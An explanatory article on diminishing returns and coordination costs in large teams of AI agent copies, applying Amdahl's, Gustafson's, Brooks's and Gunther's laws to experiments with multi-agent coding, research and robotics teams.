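# Diminishing returns and coordination costs in workforces of AI copies

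## What is a workforce of AI copies, and how is its output measured?

A workforce of AI copies is a group of running processes that all use the same trained AI model. Once a company has trained a model, it can start thousands of these processes without further training and give each one work, whereas an employer cannot copy a skilled person. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set about 10,000 such processes to work on a single mathematics problem, and some forecasts of AI's effect on science assume workforces of millions. How much a workforce produces compared with one process working alone depends on the job, how the group divides it, and what counts as output.

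### Models, copies and agents

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines a language model as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces another. A token is a short piece of text, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates its length at about 3.5 characters of English. The model's output depends on its input and on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs.

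The input for a single run is the model's context, which consists of instructions, documents and earlier messages. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the full window holds roughly 2,500 pages. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the window to a working memory, separate from the text on which the model trained. But *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that in today's coding assistants, the surrounding software reassembles the whole context for every call to the model, and nothing persists on the model's side between calls. Whatever a process has picked up since it started is either in that context or in files that it can open again.

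A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model with its own context. All copies of a model share the same weights, so two copies with the same context start as duplicates and diverge as their contexts fill with different material. An agent is a copy together with software that lets it take actions, such as running code, searching the web or editing a file, then look at the result and continue. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for long research questions, uses an orchestrator called the lead agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how the lead agent hands parts of a question to subagents, some with fixed roles such as searching or handling citations.

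### What a copy costs

Copying the weights just means copying a file, and the expense is in the chips that run them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote in March 2025 that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the specialised chips in AI data centres), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. At that ratio, the chips that trained a model can then run roughly a thousand instances of it. One loaded set of weights can also process many contexts in the same pass, so the number of copies in the sense used here can be much higher.

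Running AI copies still costs money. In September 2026, OpenAI used agents to attack the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents used about 130 billion output tokens on it, and about 300 billion on all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the price OpenAI charges the public for its GPT-6 Astra model. At that rate of $50 per million tokens, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running cost it has not published, but the estimate agrees with the "millions of dollars" its executives cited to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

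### More, faster and more capable copies

A developer with extra chips or better software can add AI labour by running more copies, running each copy faster, or training a more capable model whose copies can do tasks the old ones failed at. Discussions of AI workforces often fail to distinguish these methods, which have different effects.

A copy that runs ten times faster shortens every step of a job, including steps that have to wait for one another, while ten copies at ordinary speed shorten only the work they can divide among themselves. One fast copy can always match ten slow ones by doing their parts in turn, but the reverse is not generally true. Phil Trammell (2026) makes the same point about experiments in AI research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More computing power allows more experiments to run side by side,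 but only technological advances such as faster chips make any single experiment finish sooner.

The idea that more workers can make up for less capable ones is more contentious. The standard economic model of research, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, adds all researchers up into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under this model, some number of first-year computer-science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. The objection rests on intuition, since nobody has run the comparison, but it identifies an assumption that is easy to overlook.

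Tadepalli's own model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. A rise in efficiency acts like an increase in the number of AI workers. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping, because the tasks that only humans can do limit total output. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. Both results assume that research tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

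The different kinds of AI labour also share the same chips. A developer can often get better answers by letting each copy compute for longer on every task. But Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if each copy then needs 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The number of workers that a given stock of hardware can support therefore depends on how much computing power each one uses.

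### Three kinds of output and three examples

The "output" of a workforce of AI copies can mean the number of jobs it finishes per day, the time it takes to finish one job, or the hardest problem it can solve. A workforce may do very well by one measure and poorly by another.

- Translating 1,000 separate documents. Copies might help a lot, because nobody translating one document has to wait for, or even see, the translation of another.
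- Building one large program. Copies might help somewhat, because they can write different parts at the same time, but the parts have to fit together and a change to one can break another.
- Proving one theorem. Copies might hardly help, because the later steps of a proof rest on the earlier ones, and a second copy that finds the same proof has added nothing.

For the translators, the natural measure of output is jobs per day, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Epoch AI's model of AI production assumes that, for a given amount of training, twice the computing power runs twice as many copies and yields twice the output. Epoch AI lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions. Even for the translators, it fails once there are more copies than documents. A thousand copies can finish a batch of a thousand documents in the time one copy needs for the longest, but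 another copy would have nothing to do unless somebody split a document.

For the program, the time until it works is usually what matters, and copies can interfere with each other's work. Agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, all change the same collection of files, and Epoch AI notes that one agent's changes can conflict with another's. Programmers can keep the agents apart while they write by giving each one separate files or a separate working version of the whole collection, but somebody still has to merge the results.

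For the theorem, output is measured by whether the workforce finds a proof at all. The Navier–Stokes result is an obvious challenge to the first guess that copies hardly help. OpenAI's agents found their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, with a group on the order of 10,000 running at once. However, OpenAI's account gives no comparison with a single agent or a small team on the same problem, and the company also moved the agents to a further trained version of the model during those 88 hours. Because the number of workers and their capability changed together, the result shows that a very large team can prove a very hard theorem, but not how much the team's size contributed.

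Speed and quality are different measures of a team's output, but they are easy to confuse. Epoch AI quotes similar figures for both in Claude Research. Working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%, and the team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research quality. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, so some of its advantage in quality may have come from the extra computing rather than from the division of labour. Separating these effects requires a matched-budget comparison, in which the team and the single agent are allowed the same number of tokens or the same computing power.

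### Speedup, efficiency and the next copy

When the measure is time, the basic quantity is the speedup: the time one agent needs for a task divided by the time a team needs for the same task. If *T*(*n*) is the time that *n* copies take, then

*S*(*n*) = *T*(1) / *T*(*n*).

A 90% cut in time is a tenfold speedup. Efficiency, as engineers use the term for teams of processors, is the speedup per worker, *E*(*n*) = *S*(*n*) / *n*, where *S*(*n*) is the speedup from *n* workers. An efficiency of 1 means that *n* copies finish *n* times as fast as one. Tadepalli uses "efficiency" differently, to mean output per unit of computing power.

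Suppose that one agent needs 100 hours to build a program and ten agents need 20. The speedup is 5 and the efficiency is one half. If every agent-hour costs the same, an efficiency of one half means that the program costs twice as much to build, because the ten agents work a total of 200 agent-hours instead of 100.

A manager deciding whether to add an eleventh agent needs a third figure, the marginal product of a copy, which is the change in output when one more joins. Suppose the eleventh agent cuts the time from 20 hours to 19. The speedup rises from 5 to about 5.3, a gain of about 0.3, whereas the first ten agents added an average of 0.5 each. The team's total work rises from 200 agent-hours to 209, so the developer uses nine more agent-hours to get the program one hour earlier. That may be worthwhile for a company racing a competitor, but for few others.

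Diminishing returns set in when each further copy adds less than the one before. One cause is work that cannot be divided, which limits the speedup (Amdahl's law, from computer engineering). Another is coordination cost, the time and tokens used in dividing work, communicating, waiting and merging results, plus the rework these cause. An added worker can even reduce total output, as in Brooks's law, the software engineering rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

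Speedup is undefined for problems that a workforce can solve but a single agent never would, because there is no *T*(1) to divide by the workforce's time. An alternative measure is the share of hard problems that a team solves and a single agent does not, preferably with the same budget for both.

### Rival and nonrival output

Economists say a good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A chair is rival, and so is an hour of a plumber's time. An idea is nonrival because any number of people can use the same proof, recipe or algorithm at once without using it up.

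The distinction matters when two copies do the same work. Two carpenters who follow the same plan make two chairs, but two mathematicians who write the same proof have made only one proof. Trammell argues that doubling all the labour, capital and land that go into rival goods at least doubles output, since the same things can be done twice, but that doubling all the inputs to research might not, because the repeated work is "mostly worthless". Repeated work can still be useful as a check, since a second team that repeats an experiment can expose a mistake in the first.

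So extra researchers speed up progress only as far as research divides into different useful tasks that they can do at the same time and whose results they can combine. Translations are nonrival too, because any number of people can read the same one. Copies do well at translation because the batch contains 1,000 different documents, and a simple list is enough to stop two copies from translating the same one. A team looking for a proof has no such list, and part of its work is to find out which approaches exist and which of them are really the same.

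Nonrivalry also helps the workforce, because once one copy finds a useful lemma or a faster algorithm, every other copy only has to read it to use it.

### The "country of geniuses"

The best-known description of a workforce of copies comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The chips that trained it can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei uses the same definition to pose a question for a national security adviser about 50 million such geniuses, who take ten cognitive actions for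 every one that humans take.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei claims that this workforce could solve "very difficult problems, very fast". That claim concerns the hardest problem the workforce can solve and the time it needs for one. He makes no direct claim about jobs per day, the measure that adding instances improves most reliably. He also describes the instances as many, fast and individually brilliant, which combines all the ways of adding AI labour. Even if all his expectations are correct, they don't show how much more the millions would contribute than a few hundred equally fast geniuses.

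Amodei does give a reason to think that having more researchers matters in biology. He estimates that great discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, could come ten times as often or more if there were many more talented researchers, partly because many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. He is counting discoveries per year, which treats biology more like the pile of documents than like the single theorem. He is more cautious about individual projects. Each experiment often has to build on the last, and cells and animals grow at their own pace, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time that more intelligence cannot reduce.

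## How far can extra copies speed up work that has steps in sequence?

Amodei's caution about a cancer cure applies to any job in which some steps must wait for others, because extra copies do not shorten those steps. Computer engineers met the same limit in the 1960s, when some hoped to gain speed by connecting many processors instead of building a single faster one.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967) argued against the many-processor approach. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were data management, or "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. So even if extra processors did all the other work instantly, the whole job would run only five to seven times faster.

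The 1967 paper has no equations, but the formula that now bears Amdahl's name follows in a few lines. Suppose that one worker needs one unit of time for a job, and that a fraction *p* of that time goes on work that several workers could share. The serial fraction is then 1 − *p*. A team of *N* workers still needs 1 − *p* for the serial part, and it needs *p*/*N* for the rest if the workers split it evenly. Since the single worker needs one unit, the speedup is

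*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

As *N* grows, *p*/*N* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which it never reaches.

If a job is 95% divisible, *p* = 0.95 and the ceiling is 20. Ten copies give a speedup of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8, and 10,000 give just under 20. The first 19 copies reach half the ceiling, while the last 9,900 of the 10,000 add only about 3 to the speedup. With 10,000 copies the efficiency is 0.2%, so the average copy is idle 99.8% of the time.

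Real teams usually do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes a perfectly even split and no coordination cost. Amdahl expected two processors with a shared memory to run only 1.8 times as fast as one, since each would sometimes have to wait for the other to finish using the memory. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that the law also holds as an upper limit on speedup for small teams of AI agents.

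### Gustafson's reply

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs' serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

The difference lies in the size of the job. Amdahl's formula keeps the job fixed and asks how much sooner it ends. Gustafson pointed out that scientists who get a bigger computer normally run a more detailed simulation in about the same time as before. The calculations grow with the number of processors, but loading the program and other serial steps hardly grow at all. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the larger job. If serial steps take a share *s*′ of the team's running time, the answer is

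scaled speedup = *s*′ + (1 − *s*′) × *N*.

Suppose that one copy has to spend an hour on a glossary before any translation can start, and that each document then takes one copy an hour to translate. In 11 hours, ten copies can translate 100 documents, and a hundred copies can translate 1,000. One copy would need 1,001 hours for the larger batch, so the hundred copies are 91 times as fast.

Amdahl's serial fraction is a share of the time a single worker would need. The glossary takes one hour of that worker's 1,001, or 0.1%. Using its 9% share of the team's 11 hours instead would give a maximum speedup of 11, which is far too low. With the correct figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 91, so the two laws give the same answer for any particular job. The choice between them depends on whether more workers will mean a larger job.

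Gustafson's law is the right model for a translation agency with a long backlog. Amdahl's law is right for a company that needs one program with a fixed list of features by a certain date, because the company has no use for a program ten times as large. Amdahl's law is also right for anyone who wants a proof of one particular theorem, but a mathematics institute that would be happy with any interesting theorems is closer to the translation agency.

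Gustafson's law also depends on the serial part staying small as the job grows, which is doubtful when that part consists of human decisions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the serial fraction. If a project twice as large contains twice as many unfamiliar decisions, the maximum speedup stays the same. Under this model, agents can take on more and more routine work, but they cannot speed up novel work in the same way.

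### The critical path

Amdahl's law sorts all work into steps that nobody can share and steps that everybody can share equally. Most projects contain a good deal in between, such as two tasks that different copies can do at the same time but that neither can subdivide. Princeton's *Scheduling Parallel Computations* describes such projects with two numbers: the total work and the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. If *T*(1) is the total work and *L* is the length of the critical path, the time for *N* workers obeys

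*T*(*N*) ≥ the larger of *T*(1)/*N* and *L*.

The team cannot finish in less than *T*(1)/*N*, the time it needs when nobody is ever idle. It also cannot finish in less than *L*, because however many workers there are, a step cannot start until the step it depends on has finished.

Here is a plan for a small program:

| Task | Hours | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Design | 2 | nothing |
| B. Database | 6 | A |
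| C. User interface | 4 | A |
| D. Search | 3 | A |
| E. Help pages | 2 | A |
| F. Merging and testing | 3 | B, C, D and E |

The work totals 20 hours. The critical path, from the design through the database to the merging, takes 11 hours, so no team can speed up the work by more than a factor of 20/11, or about 1.8.

Two copies need 13 hours. After the design, one builds the database and writes the help pages while the other builds the user interface and the search, and then one copy merges everything. Three copies finish in 11 hours, and a fourth would not make the program ready any sooner. Amdahl's formula overestimates the possible speedup here. Only the design and the merging hold up every copy, and they take 5 of the 20 hours, so the formula gives a maximum speedup of 4 times. It doesn't account for the database, which one copy has to build alone.

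The order of the tasks matters too. If the two copies leave the database until last, they need 15 hours instead of 13. But an orchestrator does not have to find the perfect order. In the MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, Chen (2025) gives a proof that any schedule takes at most *T*(1)/*N* + *L*, as long as no worker sits idle while a task is ready to start. At any moment, either all the workers are busy or every available task is already under way. The workers can all be busy for at most *T*(1)/*N* in total. The rest of the time, the remaining critical path keeps shrinking, which can last for at most *L*. This bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

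Parallelism is the total work divided by the critical path. Chen's rule of thumb is that a nearly perfect speedup requires about ten times as much parallelism as workers. The program has a parallelism of 1.8, while the translation batch has a parallelism of about 500, which is enough to keep 50 copies busy. They would finish the batch in 21 hours, a speedup of 48.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, apply the same idea to agents that research questions on the web. They measure the critical path as the orchestrator's steps plus, for each round of delegation, the steps of the slowest subagent. Suppose an orchestrator takes 10 steps and sends out four subagents in one round, three of which take 5 steps each and one 25. The team takes 50 steps in total, but the critical path is 35 steps, and adding a fifth subagent would not shorten it. If the fifth subagent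 took 25 useless steps, the ratio of total steps to critical path would still rise from 1.4 to 2.1, so Wu and colleagues report this ratio alongside answer quality and tokens used.

### Faster thinking and waiting on the world

A serial step can consist of thinking, which a faster model shortens, or of waiting for something outside the model. In the earlier job with a serial fraction of 5%, say 4% is thinking and 1% is waiting for a machine, an experiment or a person. If the copies think ten times as fast, the 4% falls to 0.4%. The serial part then takes 1.4% of the original time, so the maximum speed rises from 20 to about 71 times that of one original copy.

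Another tenfold increase in thinking speed helps much less, reducing the serial part only to 1.04% and raising the ceiling to 96. Even instant thinking could not raise the ceiling above 100. Waiting makes up a fifth of the serial time at the start, more than 70% after the first increase, and 96% after the second. Amodei's geniuses, who work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would spend most of their serial time waiting.

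Faster copies still do far better than more copies in this example. If all the divisible work is thinking, ten copies at ten times the speed finish the job 43 times as fast as one ordinary copy, while a hundred ordinary copies finish it 17 times as fast. Amdahl similarly wrote in 1967 that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

The share of time that today's agents spend waiting for tools, such as a web search or a program they run, depends heavily on the task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model accounted for 71–98% of the running time across its tests. If the model responded instantly, those agents would run between 3.4 and 50 times as fast. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that tools and other software took at least as much time as the model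 in five of the ten applications they measured. In an agent that does machine-learning research, running the experiments took 90% of the time, so an instant model would make it only 1.1 times as fast. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that agents working on four tasks from astronomy and genomics also spent most of their time running code.

These shares change with the equipment. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can look limited by the model or by the tools, depending on which is slow. OpenAI ran into this when it prepared a coding model that would write about 1,000 tokens per second instead of 65. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, explain that OpenAI's own software for handling requests had always been slow, but nobody noticed while the model was slower.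 With the fast model, users would have spent much of their time waiting for that software. The engineers rebuilt it to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, which made the agents' work up to 40% faster.

Engineers cannot remove every wait in this way. A training run takes as long as its chips need, and a cell culture grows at its own pace. Human review also takes time. Kyle Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, a post on a software company's blog, describes a person who spends 30 minutes reviewing work that takes an agent two hours. If a better agent does the work in 30 seconds, the total falls from 150 minutes to about 30, so an agent 240 times as fast makes the whole task less than 5 times as fast. As thinking gets faster, training runs, laboratory work and human replies make up a growing share of the critical path, which is one reason to expect a limit on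 how much parallel work can speed up research.

### ENPIRE: eight agents and eight robots

Copies can do physical work in parallel if each one has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (June 2026) tested this with teams of one, four and eight coding agents, each in charge of its own two-armed robot. The agents had to develop software to control the robots in a task. Each agent repeatedly changed the software or its training, ran it on its robot and studied the result. The agents shared code and results through a common repository, so any of them could adopt an improvement another had found.

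In one task, Push-T, the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position. A single agent needed about five hours to reach the top score, and eight agents needed about two. In the other task, the robot inserts pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, and eight agents cut the time to near-perfect success from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The speedups are roughly 2.5 and 2.3, so the team's efficiency (speedup divided by the number of agents) was about 0.3 in both tasks.

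If serial steps alone caused the shortfall in Push-T, Amdahl's formula would imply a serial fraction of 31% and a maximum speedup of 3.2 times. The true serial fraction is probably smaller, because coordination also took time. Agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarising one another's work, and each robot stood idle more often. The tokens needed for a successful result also rose much faster than the time fell.

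But some of the research was sequential. Xiao and colleagues drew a family tree of the ideas the agents tried in the pin task, and the best idea built on a series of earlier ones. Although eight agents can test eight ideas at once, they can't test an improvement to an idea until someone has had that idea.

The measured times also leave out some serial work. Before the agents could start, they had to use feedback from people to build routines that reset the scene and judged each attempt. More robots would not have removed the need for this step, although the same routines then served all eight robots.

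### Can serial steps become parallel?

The serial fraction depends on how a job is planned, so a better plan can lower it. In the program above, suppose the designer splits the database into two parts of three hours each. The longest chain then runs through the user interface, and five copies can finish in 9 hours instead of 11. Getting below 9 hours would require splitting the user interface or shortening the design or the merging.

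Agents can also learn to plan better. Wu and colleagues trained a model to delegate web research, judging both the usefulness of each subagent's report and the team's final answer. On a test of hard-to-find facts, this shortened the critical path by 24.5% and raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with training in which all the agents shared credit for the final answer.

Tests can replace some human replies. Mathews describes an agent that made a change across 67 files in 10 programming languages within half an hour. Automated tests checked the result, and a person reviewed it in only a few minutes. However, Mathews observes that successful teams use the time they save to attempt harder projects, which require new human decisions.

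Another method is speculation, in which a worker starts on the next step before the result it depends on has arrived. Mathematicians do this when one proves a theorem assuming a lemma that another is still trying to prove. *SPORK* (2026) applies speculation to agents that wait for tools. Waiting took up 16%, 19% and 37% of their time in three sets of tasks. Tool calls are difficult to prepare in advance because the agent decides on each one only as it goes along.

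Speculation needs few extra copies when one result is much more likely than the others. Otherwise, the number of copies needed grows quickly as more steps are done at once. Suppose every step takes equally long and has five possible results. While one copy works on the first step, five others can do the second step, one for each possible result of the first, so six copies finish two steps in the time of one. Doing three steps at once takes 31 copies, six takes 3,906, and seven takes 19,531, so a workforce of 10,000 copies can work only six times as fast as one copy.

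Simulation can reduce the time spent waiting for physical trials, because a computer can run many simulated trials at once and faster than real time. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier robotics system, Eureka, that ran thousands of simulated trials a minute. But a simulator leaves out some of the friction and variation of real objects. All three coding agents in their comparison solved the Push-T task in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but two of the three failed when they used the same approach on real robots. Developers who rely on simulation therefore still need physical trials, and those trials stay on the critical path.

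## How fast do communication costs grow as a team gets larger?

Amdahl's law and the critical path limit even a team whose members never have to communicate. Real teams also have coordination costs, which usually rise with team size. The best-known explanation for this comes from software engineering.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360, a huge software project of the 1960s that finished late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that managers are wrong to measure work in "man-months", as if ten people could do in one month whatever one person does in ten. He gave three reasons why this measure fails.

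Some tasks cannot be divided. Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned. Amdahl's formula describes the limit these tasks place on speedup.

New people also have to learn the project's goals, technology and plan. The total time this takes grows in proportion to the number who join, and some of it comes from colleagues who already know the project. A new copy of an AI model starts with everything the model learned in training, but it still has to read about the project.

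People whose parts of a project affect each other have to coordinate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues and every pair contains two people. A team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225, so ten times as many people form more than 120 times as many pairs.

Suppose each pair of team members has to talk for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of 5, each person spends two hours a week talking. In a team of 50, each person spends 24.5 hours talking and has 15.5 left for other work. The team's total time for other work is highest with 40 or 41 people, at 820 hours a week, which is what 20.5 people could do if they never had to talk. A team of 50 has 775 hours, and a team of 81 has none.

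Brooks's law is that adding people to a late project makes it later. In his example, three people plan to finish 12 person-months of work in four months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people to do the work. With one month left before the deadline, the five people have seven person-months of work remaining, which will take them 1.4 months, so they finish late.

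By this arithmetic alone, adding people saves a little time, since the larger team needs 4.4 months and the original three would have needed five. But the team also has to redivide the work into five parts, which wastes some of what it has already done, and testing takes longer. If that adds three person-months, the gain is gone, and if it adds more, the project finishes later than it would have without help. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and whether it holds depends on how much rework the newcomers cause and how much time is left to recover it.

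### What studies of software teams found

Later studies mostly tested a related claim, that people in larger teams each get less done. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues analysed 201 open-source projects on GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They measured output in eight ways, such as the number of changes and the lines of code changed. Output per person was 13–21% lower in teams twice as large. It was 22–30% lower when they compared teams whose members worked with equally many colleagues and edited each other's code equally often. On these figures, a team twice as large gets 1.4 to 1.7 times as much done.

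These diminishing returns are much milder than Brooks's law, under which extra people reduce total output. Gote and colleagues also compared teams of different sizes and did not study the effect of adding people to a project that is already late. Output per person was much lower in teams whose members mostly edited code that someone else had written, which does fit Brooks's explanation.

Two research groups at ETH Zürich reached opposite conclusions about how output grows with team size. Didier Sornette's group reported that output rose faster than team size in 104 of 164 projects, while Ingo Scholtes's group found that it rose more slowly in all 58 of theirs. Most of Sornette's projects had fewer than 50 contributors and all of Scholtes's had more, so both groups suspected that the choice of projects explained the disagreement. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*,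 applied each group's method to the other's projects and found that the methods mattered more. Sornette's group seems to have dropped every period without a statistically significant trend, which removed the slopes near zero and raised the average. The results of Scholtes's group depended strongly on the first few days of each project.

The negative relationship has held up better since then. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis by Gote and colleagues on ten projects, using four tools to extract the data. Output per person was lower in larger teams whichever tool they used, although some results about who worked with whom changed with the tool. Large open-source teams therefore probably get less done per person, but the evidence on teams of fewer than about 20 people is mixed.

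### The Universal Scalability Law

The performance analyst Neil Gunther devised a formula for computer systems that covers both diminishing returns and outright decline. He called it the Universal Scalability Law:

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1)).

Here *C*(*N*) is the output of *N* workers as a multiple of one worker's output. The constant σ represents time lost waiting for shared resources. For example, if only one agent at a time can merge its changes into a program, the others have to queue. The constant κ represents the work of keeping everyone consistent. When one agent changes a function that the others use, each of them has to learn of the change and adapt. If both constants are zero, output is proportional to the number of workers. If only κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ as the serial fraction.

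The reason that output can fall is easier to see in the time the team needs for a fixed amount of work, which is the inverse of *C*(*N*):

1/*C*(*N*) = (1 − σ)/*N* + σ + κ(*N* − 1).

The first term is the work that the team shares, and it shrinks as the team grows. The second stays the same, and the third rises by κ with each extra worker. In a small team, an extra worker takes more time off the first term than they add to the third. The two amounts are equal at *N* = √((1 − σ)/κ), and beyond that size each extra worker slows the team down.

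Suppose that σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001. The table compares the output with and without the cost of staying consistent:

| Workers | Output with waiting only (κ = 0) | Output with both costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

When both costs apply, output peaks near 31 workers, at about 9 times that of one worker. A hundred workers produce slightly less than ten do, and a thousand produce less than one working alone.

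Better tools for staying consistent would allow a larger team, but output would not grow in proportion. If κ were a hundred times smaller, the peak would move from 31 workers to 308, but output there would be only 17.8, because waiting alone limits it to 20. κ would have to be about 100,000 times smaller than in the table to move the peak to 10,000 workers, the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team. Such a small κ is plausible for translators who never need to see each other's documents, but much less so for programmers who all change the same program.

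Estimating σ and κ requires measuring output at several team sizes and fitting the curve, because a job description isn't enough to work them out. In a few experiments with AI agents, performance does peak and then fall as the team grows. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams of Qwen2.5-72B agents correctly answered 61% of abstract algebra exam questions with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The decline also appeared when every team had the same context length, which suggests that it was caused by coordination rather than overlong contexts. But the exact percentages fit a test of 51 questions, in which case the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of only four questions.

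### Teams of up to five coding agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured coordination costs more directly, in experiments released in March 2026 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. Their teams had one to five agents, all running the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each team had to write 20 short Python functions for a mathematics library, a sales-data program or a drawing library. In each round, the agents saw an updated task list and could write code, run tests and send messages.

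Some functions depended on others. In the mathematics library, for example, the function for the variance needed the one for the mean, which needed the one for the sum. The experimenters varied how many of the 20 functions formed such a chain:

| Project | Functions in a chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit on speedup for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
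| Serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, a program assigned every function to an agent before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. The median speedup was 1.36. Teams generally gained most on the parallel projects, as Amdahl's law predicts, but even there Mieczkowski and colleagues found speedups significantly below the law's limit.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks, and the median speedup fell to 0.88, so the typical team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. The slowdown occurred with all three models.

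Much of the lost time came from agents interfering with each other's work. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to use two decimal places while another planned to use three. Agents also edited the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had already finished, and started on functions before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests was 19 in self-organising teams and 4 in preassigned ones.

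Self-organising teams also sent more messages than teams with assigned tasks, and the number rose with team size. They had more rounds in which the agents talked but finished nothing. One agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. Assigning the tasks did not eliminate unproductive messages. In one run on a mixed project, 45% of replies achieved nothing, including several in which an idle agent congratulated its teammate on finishing a task.

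Choosing their own tasks did help agents work around slow teammates. The slowest agent in each round finished a median of 2.64 seconds after the average agent in preassigned teams, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-organising teams. When tasks are preassigned, agents that need a slow teammate's functions have to wait for them, whereas agents that can choose take over unfinished tasks.

Token use depended on both the project and the method. Overall, preassigned teams' token use rose roughly in proportion to their speed. On serial projects, however, these teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were on average only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organising teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

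Two features of the experiment probably distort the gap between the two methods, in opposite directions. The preassigned teams did not have to make a plan, because the experimenters had already divided the project into 20 functions and specified each one, and a program then handed them out. On a real project, somebody would have to spend time on this. On the other hand, only self-organising teams ran out of rounds. The experimenters repeated 91 such runs and left out those that never finished, which makes the figure of 0.88 look better than it should.

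The functions were also so short that sending a few messages could take as long as writing a function. Coordination should take a smaller share of the time on a project whose parts each take hours. Teams of five are too small to show where output would peak, so Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing Gunther's law to future work.

Still, other experiments have also found that agents work best together when somebody has settled who does what. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as efficient partners when they can use one another like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but less effective as equals with no clear hierarchy. Coordination is even harder when agents have conflicting loyalties. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks with a shared resource, such as a budget or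 a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some teams stalled as they grew.

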